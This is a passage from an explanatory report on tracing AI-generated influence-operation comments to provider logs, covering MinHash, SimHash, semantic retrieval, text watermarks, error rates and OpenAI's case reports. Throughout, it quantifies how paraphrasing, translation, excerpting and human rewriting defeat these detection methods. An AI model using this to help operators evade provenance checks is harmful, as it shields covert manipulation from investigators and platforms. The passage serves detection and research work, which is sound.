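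If *s* is the Jaccard similarity, the chance that one band agrees completely is *s*⁵. The chance that all 20 bands fail to agree is (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. So the chance of finding the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. For the Marlow comment this gives:

| Change before posting | Shared sequences / all distinct sequences | Jaccard similarity | Chance of finding the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23/23 | 1.00 | 100% |
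| Last sentence moved to the front | 21/25 | 0.84 | Over 99.9% |
| One interior word replaced | 20/26 | 0.77 | 99.8% |
| Two separated interior words replaced | 17/29 | 0.59 | 76% |
| Three separated interior words replaced | 14/32 | 0.44 | 28% |
| Four separated interior words replaced | 11/35 | 0.31 | 6% |

The steep drop is deliberate. Leskovec notes that a well-designed index examines only a small fraction of the texts but will miss some similar ones. The provider can choose where the drop occurs by changing the bands. With 50 bands of 2 numbers, the search would almost certainly find the comment with three changes. It would also pick up about 39% of all pairs with a similarity of 0.1, and in a log of a billion generations, those could easily be too many to score.

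The 28% applies to one comment. If the platform sends all seven and the user has changed three separated words in each, the search has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the comments are of similar length and that each search succeeds or fails independently. Finding one may be enough, because it leads back to the request and the other six comments.

A provider that starts from a suspicious account may not need an index. If it has collected a million posts about the dam, checking them against seven comments takes seven million comparisons, or seven seconds at a million per second. It can score every pair, with a threshold low enough to catch the comment with three changes. An investigator with only a public search engine can do something similar by searching for several short phrases in quotation marks, such as "like mine will pay for it twice", which all three edits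 leave intact.

### SimHash

SimHash is a more compact alternative that reduces a whole text to a single code, often of 64 bits (ones and zeros). The software first gives each word sequence in the text its own code of the same length. It then sets each bit of the final code to whichever value is more common at that position across the sequences' codes. Unlike cryptographic hashes, SimHash tends to give similar texts similar codes, so the software compares two texts by counting the bits that differ.

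A SimHash code takes 8 bytes, against 400 for the MinHash signature above. It works best on long texts, where one edit changes only a small share of the votes. Replacing a word in a 1,000-word article should change one or two of the 64 bits. In the Marlow comment, where only 23 sequences vote, the same edit should change about ten bits, and the version with three changes should differ in about 18. Two unrelated texts differ in about 32. In a large log, a search that allows 18 differences would match many unrelated comments. SimHash would be a sensible choice for articles like those in No Bell, but MinHash or a direct comparison is better for short comments.

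### Short posts, stock phrases and excerpts

Very short posts are hard to match with any method that counts word sequences. "Stop the Marlow dam right now" has six words and only four three-word sequences. Changing "dam" to "project" breaks three of them, and the score drops to 1/7, or 0.14. Edit distance gives a higher score of 0.79. But even a perfect match is weak evidence for a post this short, since any opponent of the dam might write it. Operators who ask for short character limits make their comments harder to match, even if unintentionally. OpenAI found such requests from a Chinese group that posted comments against US tariffs.

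Stock phrases are a problem in longer comments too, because the basic Jaccard score counts every sequence equally. "Who asked us" counts as much as "dam goes ahead", although the first could come from a complaint about parking fees. Software can give more weight to sequences that are rare in a large collection of ordinary posts. For a local campaign, that collection should include real comments about the dam, because "the Marlow dam" would be very rare on Facebook as a whole but would appear in almost every comment under the newspaper's story.

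Excerpts cause a different kind of failure, because even an exact copy can have a very low similarity score. Suppose someone posts 25 consecutive words, unchanged, from a 600-word generated article. The article has 598 sequences, and the post has 23, all of which are in the article. If no sequence repeats, the Jaccard similarity is 23/598, or about 0.04, and the index with 20 bands has roughly a 1 in 600,000 chance of finding the pair.

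This could happen with the Marlow comments even though they're short. If the chatbot returns all seven in a single reply, the log may store them as one text of about 175 words. A search for one comment, even if it was copied perfectly, would then produce a score of about 0.13 and almost certainly miss the match. The software needs to split the reply into separate comments before indexing it. Real operators work in batches. In Fish Food, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. A scam operation described by OpenAI translated a whole fake WhatsApp conversation from Chinese in a single block, then had about half a dozen accounts act it out for the victim, so each WhatsApp message was an excerpt from one long generation.

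A batch of comments is easy to split at line breaks or numbering, but an article has no obvious place to cut. For a direct comparison, the software can divide the number of shared sequences by the number of sequences in the post. This measure, called containment, gives the 25-word excerpt a perfect score of 1. Containment doesn't help with the index of bands, which still depends on Jaccard similarity.

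The provider can split each article into overlapping passages before indexing it, for instance 50 words long with a new one starting every 25 words. Any 25-word excerpt then falls entirely inside at least one passage. Its similarity to that passage is 23/48, or 0.48, which raises the chance of finding it to about 40%. That is still low for unedited text, and the 600-word article now needs 23 index entries instead of one. Shorter passages would raise the chance further but also make the index larger.

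## Matching text that a model or a person has rewritten

Suppose someone rewords the whole Marlow comment before it goes up on Facebook:

> Electricity cost me more this winter, again. Build the Marlow dam and households like ours get charged double. Nobody checked with us first.

A reader would recognise the same complaint in both versions, with the same points in the same order. But of the 43 distinct three-word sequences in the two versions, they share only "the Marlow dam". This gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.02, and an index built on word sequences would almost never return the pair.

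Language models can reword short texts this thoroughly. *PTEB* (2025), a test of software that represents meaning as numbers, used three models to paraphrase texts from standard collections. A judge model rated how well the paraphrases kept the meaning, with averages from 4.26 to 4.44 out of 5. The normalised edit distances were 0.55 to 0.81, or similarities of roughly 0.45 down to 0.19. Changing "families" to "households" in the Marlow comment left a similarity of 0.93.

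The matches OpenAI described in Fish Food, Trolling Stone and No Bell were identical or nearly identical to the logged text. Evidence on finding reworded text comes from research, and most of it goes back to one 2023 experiment.

### Searching by meaning

Semantic retrieval searches the log for generations that mean the same as a post, even if the wording differs. It uses an encoder, a program trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers). The provider encodes every generation once and stores the vectors. When a post arrives, the provider encodes it the same way and looks for the nearest stored vectors.

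The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way with two. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.

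The software finds the highest similarity score in the whole log and reports a possible match if that score exceeds the threshold. An exact copy scores 1 and a reworded text usually scores less, so lowering the threshold catches heavier rewording but also flags more people who happened to write something similar. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that providers run this search over everything their models write.

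Krishna and colleagues also tested BM25, an older search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share. For each word shared by the post and a generation, BM25 adds a weight that is higher the rarer the word is in the log. Under the usual formula, a word that appears in half of 15 million generations has a weight of about 0.7, and one that appears in only 150 has a weight of about 11.5. If "Marlow" is that rare, it counts about 17 times as much as a word like "this". BM25 ignores word order, so moving a sentence doesn't change the score. However, it doesn't match "power bill" with "electricity".

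Raw BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, which makes it hard to set a threshold. Krishna and colleagues used BM25 to pick the best candidate and then calculated a simpler score for that pair, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The two Marlow comments share eight words and contain 48 words in total, so they score 16/48, or 0.33.

Suppose a real resident writes: "We live below the Marlow dam site and nobody asked us. If it goes ahead this winter, families like mine will have to move." The resident is worried about losing a home and doesn't mention electricity bills. Yet the comment shares 15 words with the generated one and scores 0.61. Any threshold low enough to flag the reworded comment would also flag the resident's.

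A good encoder should separate these two better, but encoders can miss a negation. P-SP, the encoder that Krishna and colleagues used, averages the vectors for the pieces of a text, and one added "not" barely changes the average. If a neighbour writes that families will *not* pay twice, the post's vector could therefore be very close to that of the generated comment that they will. Newer encoders process words in context and may handle this better, but a reviewer would still have to check whether the matched post takes the same side as the generated comment.

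### The search of 15 million generations

To test their idea, Krishna and colleagues first built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on novels with several English translations, because two translations of the same French paragraph are paraphrases of each other. DIPPER can reword several sentences at once, and its settings control how many words it changes and how much it reorders the text. Three English teachers and editors rated 60 of its paraphrases, and 81% kept all or nearly all of the meaning. At the setting that changed the most words, 70% did.

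For the main test, the researchers used two databases of 15 million generations each, one from a language model trained on books and the other from a version trained on Wikipedia. They paraphrased 2,000 generations and searched for the originals, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written passages, a rate they considered probably too high for real use. BM25 detected 97.3% of the paraphrases in the book set and 80.4% in the Wikipedia set.

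As the database grew from one million to 15 million generations, detection fell by only one percentage point for books but by 9.6 points for Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues discuss the risk that a large database contains many entries with similar meanings, especially on popular topics. Encyclopedia articles about related subjects share names and facts, which is probably why detection fell more for Wikipedia. Comments about a single dam would resemble each other even more closely.

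A real log would be far larger than either database. At five million requests a day, which the researchers called a conservative estimate, a provider would collect nearly two billion generations in a year, more than 100 times as many as in the test. They noted that probably only a provider could test at that scale, since nobody else has the data.

Storage and computing look manageable. The paper estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take up about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Searching 15 million entries took one second on an ordinary 14-core processor, so searching a month of ChatGPT's output should take about 130 seconds. The researchers also suggested searching only the period when someone probably generated the text. If the Marlow comment appeared on 3 March, the provider could start with the last week of February and the first days of March,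 which would exclude most of the log.

BM25 did better than P-SP in most of the tests, although it doesn't account for meaning. In one comparison, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, wrote long answers to questions and DIPPER reworded them at its heaviest setting. BM25 matched 97.8% of the reworded answers to a database of 3,000 generations, and P-SP matched 87.7%. Even heavy paraphrasing by DIPPER leaves many names and ordinary words in place, and a 300-token text usually keeps enough of them for BM25 to find a match.

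The two methods did much worse on text from GPT-3.5, the most capable model in the study. When it continued passages from Wikipedia and DIPPER reworded the output, they found only 37% to 66% of the paraphrases, even in a database of 3,000 entries. Here P-SP beat BM25. DIPPER kept the meaning of these texts less reliably than in the other tests, which may partly explain the low rates. The paper gives these figures in an appendix without explaining them, and the "80% to 97%" in its abstract covers only the 15-million-entry databases.

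The detection rates also don't measure how often the search found the right entry, because a paraphrase counted as detected if *any* entry in the database scored above the threshold. That is good enough for a teacher who only wants to know whether a model wrote an essay. An investigator needs the right entry, because it leads to the account and the other six Marlow comments.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reported that repeated machine paraphrasing reduced this retrieval method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. Repeated paraphrasing can also change a text's meaning. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a study of watermarks, reported that measured similarity to the original fell to 0.68 after eight rounds. A search by meaning should miss a text whose meaning has changed, so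 a low detection rate after many rounds is not entirely a failure of the search.

Besides the gaps in any single provider's log, Krishna and colleagues listed several other limits:

- Models sometimes reproduce famous human texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, which would then match the log. The paper suggests checking the training data as well.
- No formula connects the threshold and the length of a text to the error rate. Each provider would have to measure this on its own data.
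- Aaronson's privacy objection applies to this search too. The researchers proposed admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of queries and answering only yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer would protect the novelist whose log entry resembles a post, but the platform would learn nothing about the other six comments unless the provider followed up the match itself. The researchers argued that detecting AI text could justify temporarily overriding a user's request to erase data under European privacy law, a position that providers have mostly not adopted.

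### Why short comments are harder

The direct comparisons between detectors used passages of 300 tokens, about ten times as long as the Marlow comment. Krishna and colleagues also excluded every generation shorter than 50 tokens from the large databases. The most quoted results therefore provide little evidence about comments under a newspaper story.

In one experiment on length, researchers cut paraphrased texts down to their opening words and searched for them among two million generations. BM25 detected fewer than 25% of the texts at 20 tokens. The rate then rose quickly and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The Marlow comment is around 30 tokens long, within the range where the rate rises quickly, so a few words more or less could change its chance of detection a lot.

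Even this test doesn't quite reproduce the situation, because only the search text was short and the database entries kept their full length. If the software has split the batch of seven, the log entry for the Marlow comment would be as short as the post. This should help, because the whole entry is relevant to the post. But a log full of short comments would contain many more near neighbours for each post. No published study appears to have measured semantic retrieval on short social media posts, in 2023 or since.

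As with lightly edited comments, one match may be enough to expose the whole batch. Even if each search had only a 20% chance of finding a reworded comment, seven independent searches would have a 79% chance of finding at least one.

A provider that starts from a suspicious account can again compare every pair. If the newspaper's story has 400 comments, that takes 2,800 comparisons, and a person can read the 20 closest pairs without relying on a threshold. The reworded Marlow comment only has to rank near the top of 400 comments, which is much easier than standing out in a log of a billion generations.

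### Four kinds of rewriting

Rewording leaves a text's meaning mostly intact, which is why semantic retrieval has a chance. Other changes leave different information behind:

| Change | What might appear on Facebook | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Electricity cost me more this winter, again. Build the Marlow dam and households like ours get charged double…" | The claims, their order and most names |
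| Translation | "La luz me volvió a subir este invierno. Si la presa Marlow sale adelante, familias como la mía la pagarán dos veces…" | The claims, their order, names and numbers, but almost no words |
| Cutting and merging | A long post about local taxes that includes "families like mine will pay for it twice" | The exact wording of a fragment, but little of the original's overall meaning |
| Keeping only the idea | "So I fund this thing through my taxes and then again on my bill? Great deal." | The argument about paying twice |

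Rewriting makes matching harder only if it happens outside the provider's service. If the user asks the same chatbot to reword or translate a comment, the log also contains the new version, and an ordinary search for copied text will find it.

#### Translation

In several of OpenAI's cases, including the Burke Institute comments and the fake WhatsApp conversation, ChatGPT produced the text in the audience's language, so an investigator could search the log for that text without cross-language matching.

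When somebody translates a generation elsewhere, BM25 has almost no shared words to match. The Spanish comment in the table shares only the word "Marlow" with the English one, and a Russian version would write even that in different letters. An encoder trained on several languages can place a text and its translation close together, or the provider can translate the post into the language of the log before searching. That translation would be a reworded version of the original, much like DIPPER's training data, so the provider could probably do no better than the rates for paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues did not test this.

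Translation poses a different difficulty, because there are only so many reasonable ways to translate a single sentence. If two strangers ask a model to translate the same slogan, both may receive the same words, and a match with one log entry would not show which of them published the translation.

#### Cutting and merging

In a preliminary test with two million generations from the book set, Krishna and colleagues found that BM25 detected 86.2% of texts cut to half their length. When they joined half of one generation to half of another, the rate rose to 94.7%, possibly because the joined text was as long as a normal entry and could match either of two originals. For joined texts made from paraphrases, the rate fell to 56.1%.

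Both halves of these merged texts came from a model. A generated passage is harder to find inside a person's own writing. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed this by placing generated text in longer human-written passages, in one piece or in three, so that it made up 25% or 10% of the total. The search by Krishna and colleagues, again using BM25, eventually performed worse as the passages grew longer, because it compares whole texts and each added human sentence made the passage less like the log entry.

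The provider can reduce this problem by dividing a long post into short passages and searching for each one, as it would when looking for an excerpt from an article. But each passage then has the weaknesses of any short text. If 10% of a 1,000-token post is generated and spread across three places, the generated fragments average about 33 tokens, roughly the length of one Marlow comment.

#### Human rewriting

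When people paraphrase a text carefully, much of its meaning survives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to remove the watermark from a text while keeping its length and meaning, and offered $100 gift certificates for the best work. Every writer scored far above 0.7 on P-SP, the level that earlier research associated with expert paraphrases. By comparison, Krishna and colleagues found that random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09 on average.

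This suggests that a search using P-SP could have traced many of the students' versions, at least in a small database. For the human rewrites, however, the study's main text reports only how well the watermark survived. It compares retrieval with watermarking only on machine paraphrases and mixed text. It is still unknown how often retrieval finds text that a person has deliberately rewritten.

An operator may also take only an idea from the chatbot and write the comment from scratch. The post and the log then share the argument and perhaps the timing, a link or a hashtag. Anyone in the district could have come up with the argument about paying twice for the dam, so a shared argument is very weak evidence about a single post. A rare hashtag, like the one in the Takaichi case, would be more useful.

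*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared the claims in more than 20,000 academic peer reviews. Reviews of the same paper shared more claims when models wrote them than when people did, even if a model had polished the human reviews. This overlap helps to identify machine-written reviews, but it makes tracing one to a particular user harder, because a model can give different users the same ideas. If 50 people ask for objections to the Marlow dam, many of them may receive the one about power bills.

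A related method doesn't search a provider's stored output. To test a suspicious peer review, *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) has a model write a new review of the same paper, encodes both reviews, and flags the suspicious one if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A platform could try something similar by generating its own comments against the dam and comparing posts with them. But comments from hundreds of residents with the same complaint would also resemble the generated ones, so the platform couldn't tell who had used a model.

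### Comparison with text watermarks

Watermarking offers another way to recognise a model's text after editing. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues studied, a formula marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model chooses each token, and the model slightly favours those tokens. The detector later counts them. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* tokens contains *s* green ones, the strength of the evidence is

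*z* = (*s* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

Rewriting rarely removes the whole surplus of green tokens, so more text can make up for the weaker signal. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the detector requires a *z* of 4. If green tokens remain 50% more common than chance after a rewrite, the detector needs 192 tokens, and if they are only 25% more common, it needs 768. This fits the experiment with the graduate students, in which the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise a rewrite, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

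The two studies favour different methods. Krishna and colleagues found that after the heaviest paraphrasing of 300-token answers from GPT-2 XL, the watermark detector caught 55.8% and retrieval with BM25 caught 97.8%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues started with 1,000-token passages and also found that retrieval did as well as or better than the watermark on machine paraphrases. The watermark did better when human writing surrounded the generated text, particularly with a detector that searched for the stretch with the strongest sign of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues judged watermarks more reliable overall because detection kept improving as the text got longer.

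For political comments, that advantage is mostly theoretical. A campaign would need about 27 comments like the Marlow ones to reach 800 tokens. An investigator could combine several comments into one test, and *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes theoretical work that supports testing many posts from one account together. But the seven Marlow comments appear under seven names, so the investigator would already have to suspect that they belong together, which is what the match is supposed to establish.

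Watermarks have become much more common since these experiments. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic announced a watermark based on the same approach in August 2026 and says it is also adding it to older Claude models. Watermarks are still hard to detect in short text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector recognised 39% of unedited 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. The seven Marlow comments total about 210 tokens, so even without any rewriting the detector would probably miss the watermark more than half the time.

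Those results may not carry over to Gemini or Claude, because outsiders cannot inspect the versions that the companies run. Nemecek and colleagues concluded from earlier research that text watermarks largely survive light editing, become much weaker after paraphrasing and do not survive translation. Each provider uses its own keys, and there is no shared detector, so an investigator would have to check with each provider separately. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detection service that is open only to selected enterprises checking their own output, with wider access planned.

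A detected watermark would also reveal less than a match in the log. The published version of SynthID-Text embeds no information about the user, and Anthropic says the same of its own watermark, though Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can verify this. Anthropic's detector could indicate that Claude helped write a comment, but it could not identify the account, the request or the other comments in the batch.

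Claude may have "helped" only slightly with a text that carries its watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a way to estimate the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only cleaned it up or translated it. The same could happen to a resident who writes a complaint about the dam in Spanish and asks Claude for an English version. A log match would also indicate Claude's involvement, but the log would include the resident's draft, so a reviewer could see that the complaint was the resident's.

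The watermark's main advantage is that it stays in the text after the provider has deleted its own copy. Semantic retrieval would then have nothing to search, but the watermark in a 1,000-word article might still show that Claude was involved. Investigators would need other evidence to find out who requested the article.

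## False matches, missed matches and what a result proves

Whether a provider compares words or meanings, it has to choose how similar a generated text and a post must be to count as a match, and any threshold will produce some false matches and miss some real ones. A false match could get a resident's Facebook account investigated because a stranger's chat contained a similar complaint, while a missed match leaves a sockpuppet account running.

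### Why a 1% error rate is too high

The false positive rate is the share of unrelated posts that a method wrongly reports as matches. Krishna and colleagues set it at 1% in their tests. At that rate, a search of a whole platform would wrongly report about 10,000 of every million unrelated posts as matches.

In an invented example, a platform supplies 10 million posts, and 1,000 of them are copies of logged generations. The search finds 80% of those copies, or 800. It also wrongly reports 1% of the other 9,999,000 posts as matches, which is about 100,000. Fewer than one report in a hundred is correct, and a full-time reviewer spending two minutes on each would need more than a year and a half to check them all.

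The share of reports that are right is the method's precision. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a paper on generated images and video, gives the formula:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of posts that truly match, *T* is the share of true matches that the search finds, and *F* is the false positive rate. When *π* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *F*:

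| False positive rate | False reports | True reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10,000 | 800 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 | 800 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 100 | 800 | 89% |
| 1 in a million | About 10 | 800 | 99% |

In practice a stricter threshold would also reduce the number of true reports, because it misses more reworded comments. But even if the strictest search found only 200 of the 1,000, about 95% of its reports would be correct.

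The other way to improve precision is to search posts that are more likely to have come from the model. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are right. If half are AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are right. A platform can raise the proportion of model-written posts by choosing which posts it sends. Suppose it sends 1,000 posts from accounts it already distrusts, and 200 of them came from the model. Even at a 1% false positive rate, the search returns 160 true reports and eight false ones.

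All of this assumes that the provider knows its false positive rate, which is hard to measure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector with thresholds set to flag 1% of human writing in standard test collections. On real web pages it wrongly flagged more than that, and the errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. That detector judges style and doesn't search a log, but a provider could make the same kind of mistake. If it sets its threshold on ordinary Facebook posts and then searches comments about the Marlow dam, it will get far more false matches than it planned.

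Confirming a very low false-match rate also takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, the provider would have to test about three million unrelated posts without a false match. Krishna and colleagues used a few thousand human-written passages in their Wikipedia tests, which is far too few to confirm a rate that low. Posts from before the provider released its first model would make a good test set, since none of them can be copies of its output.

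### Chance matches in a large log

A post's chance of a false match also depends on how many generations the software compares it with. *The Stable Signature* (2023) deals with a similar problem in images, where software compares a hidden code with the codes of *N* users. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a false match. With a million entries in the log, a post has a 0.1% chance of a false match. With 15 million, the size of the largest published test, the chance is 1.5%. With a billion it is about 63%, and with ten billion a false match is practically certain. To limit false matches to one per million posts with a billion entries, the provider would need a method that produces only one in a million billion comparisons.

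Limiting the search by date reduces chance matches as well as computing time. If the billion entries cover a year, two weeks contain about 38 million of them, and the 63% falls to just under 4%. But the search will miss an operator who generated the comments a month before posting them.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely, but errors in matching comments are neither. Most posts resemble nothing in the log, while "Stop the dam" resembles thousands of entries. Krishna and colleagues were fairly unconcerned about this. They argued that the longer two texts are, the less likely they are to say the same thing throughout, and that a person's text on a popular topic will more often overlap with several entries together than closely match any one of them. The first argument is sound for a 300-token answer but much weaker for a 25-word comment about electricity bills.

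Watermarks that identify individual users have the same weakness. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that, with some designs, false detections rise steeply as the number of users grows or the text gets shorter.

### Seven weak matches

Several weak matches can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that each of the seven Marlow comments has a 5% chance of matching some unrelated post under the newspaper's story. The chance that at least one does is 30%, so a single match means little. The chance of at least three is about 0.4%. For at least six it is

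7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0000001

or about once in ten million trials. A provider that ran this test on ten million users' batches should still expect about one false result.

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the comments match independently of one another, and comments on one theme don't. Suppose a local campaign group hands out a leaflet with seven arguments against the dam. A teacher pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a comment on each argument, and residents repeat the same arguments on Facebook. All seven of the chatbot's comments now have lookalikes on Facebook because both sets came from the leaflet.

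Even a small chance of such a leaflet can ruin the estimate. Suppose one exists in only 1% of cases and raises each comment's chance of a false match to 80%, while in the other 99% the chance is slightly lower than before, so the average is still 5%. At least six comments will then match in about one trial in 170.

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much a shared theme raises similarity scores. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and encoded the answers as vectors. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to the same request will score high even if they say different things. Among pairs that expressed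 different ideas, they found that the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored about 0.11.

The two papers disagree about whether models are unusually repetitive, but the objection is the more useful result for matching. A threshold of 0.8 would reject nearly every post about something else but accept many posts that merely answer the same question. Neither experiment measured how similar comments written by people would be, so it is unknown how closely real residents' comments about a dam would resemble each other.

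Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, accept that weak signals can become meaningful across many texts, but only if the texts are sufficiently independent and the method accounts for repeated prompts and duplicated content. To account for these, a provider could run the seven comments against an older set of residents' comments about the dam, written before the request. If five of the seven match there too, the matches under the newspaper's story are very weak evidence.

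Some evidence of a match doesn't depend on a shared theme. People who read the same leaflet may make similar arguments, but that wouldn't explain word-for-word copies of six separate comments, like those in Fish Food. Posting order can also help, because seven comments posted in random order would match the order in which the chatbot listed them only once in 5,040 times.

### Innocent explanations

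Even an exact match between a post and the log can have nothing to do with an influence operation.

The user may have pasted in a post that already existed. A resident who reads Spanish more easily than English might copy the Marlow comment from Facebook and ask for a translation. The provider's log would then contain the comment word for word, under the account of someone who only wanted to understand it. Requests to change supplied text are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 24% of messages as writing, and according to a summary by the United Nations University, two-thirds of writing tasks involve changing text that the user supplied. That is about one message in six.

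The obvious remedy for false matches with posts that users pasted into their prompts is to separate the user's input from the model's output and search only the output. But Krishna and colleagues suggested searching prompts and outputs joined together, because an operator might build a long text from many short requests. That would bring all the pasted posts back into the search. A provider could store the two together and label which parts came from the user.

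Labels aren't quite enough, because a chatbot often repeats what the user gave it. A user might paste in the Marlow comment, ask for a grammar check, and get it back unchanged. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) looked for web text in models' answers. To correct for this repetition, they took the length of each matching string and subtracted the length of the longest stretch that also appeared in the prompt. The normalised Marlow comment has 122 characters, so the result is 0 if the user pasted in all of it, and 83 if the user wrote only the 39-character first sentence and the model added the rest.

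Time order settles many of the remaining cases, since a post older than the log entry can't be a copy of it. But the text of a post can be newer than its displayed date. Someone could post "Great story!" on 1 March, generate the Marlow comment on 3 March and edit it into the post on 4 March, and the post might still display 1 March. Text can also be older than it seems, because the earliest copy investigators find may not be the original, which could have been in a private group or on a page that no longer exists. If even one of the seven comments turns out to be older than the request, investigators need to re-examine the whole batch, because the user may have been collecting residents' comments.

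Checking that the text was generated before it was posted doesn't rule out a false match when someone unconnected to the user copies the post. A neighbour who likes the Marlow comment might paste it under her own name, and her post would still match the earlier generation. A campaign group might also openly ask a chatbot for a template letter, which 200 real members then post to express their own views. If one comment appears on 40 accounts, the account that posted it first is the best candidate for a link to the user, and investigators need other evidence about the remaining 39.

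Two users can also receive similar text. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. So an operator might get a Marlow comment from one company's model while a teacher gets nearly the same comment from another's. If the platform asks the teacher's provider, the match will lead to the teacher. The provider could detect a cliché in its own log by counting how many accounts received an equally close text, but that count would miss another company's customer.

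Sometimes text matches because the model and the person posting drew on the same source. Aerni and colleagues found that 8% to 15% of the text from 2024 models overlapped with strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. Only about 2.5% of generations contained a copied string of 100 characters. A shared source could therefore explain a match on the first sentence of the Marlow comment, but probably not a match on the complete comment.

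Once a reviewer has ruled these explanations out, a match shows that the text passed through a particular account before it appeared in public, but not who moved it from there to the platform. The news site The Record reported that even in Fish Food, OpenAI could not independently confirm how the generated material came to be posted. Phan and colleagues argue that an internal flag, a public label, an enforcement action and a legal accusation each need a different standard of evidence. One reworded match might justify reviewing the account's history, but it would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

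### When a search finds nothing

A search may find nothing because a person or another company's model wrote the post, because the provider deleted the log entry, or because someone rewrote the text too heavily for the search to match it.

How much an empty result means depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain provider's model wrote a comment. If the search finds 80% of that provider's texts and comes back empty, the chance falls to

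(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the provider has deleted 60% of the relevant entries, the same search can find only 32% of its texts, and an empty result lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%. If the provider has deleted all of them, an empty result leaves the chance at 50%.

Krishna and colleagues suggested that a provider facing a lawsuit over malicious text could use its stored outputs to prove its innocence. That would work for a provider that keeps every output, although it would clear only that provider. If the provider keeps outputs for 30 days and the text is three months old, finding no match would not show whether its model generated the text.

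One failed search involved a set of X accounts that began attacking OpenAI in late 2025, claiming that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called the claims entirely false. In June 2026 it reported that none of the accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. Text matching alone therefore showed no connection between the accounts and any ChatGPT user.

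OpenAI connected the two groups through their behaviour. A user in the Chinese group behind the comments against US tariffs had generated a post about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks, and accounts from the data-breach group reposted it. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours of each other.

A repost is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can repost anything. The quoted tweet is stronger evidence because OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them appeared to be fake. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all without relying on OpenAI's assessment, which matters because OpenAI was the target and had an interest in discrediting the accounts. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably part of the same network.

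It did not explain why the search found no generated text. The operators may have written the posts themselves or used one of the open-weight models that Chinese operators are said to run on their own machines. People spreading a story about a breach at ChatGPT also had an obvious reason not to use ChatGPT to draft it.

OpenAI was more cautious about another overlap in the same report. An X account that posted one of the tariff group's generated cartoons had also shared images of the Philippine president that accounts from Nine-emdash Line had posted earlier. OpenAI considered this insufficient to conclusively prove that the two operations were connected, but wrote that it added to the impression of linked activity on X amplifying influence efforts from China.

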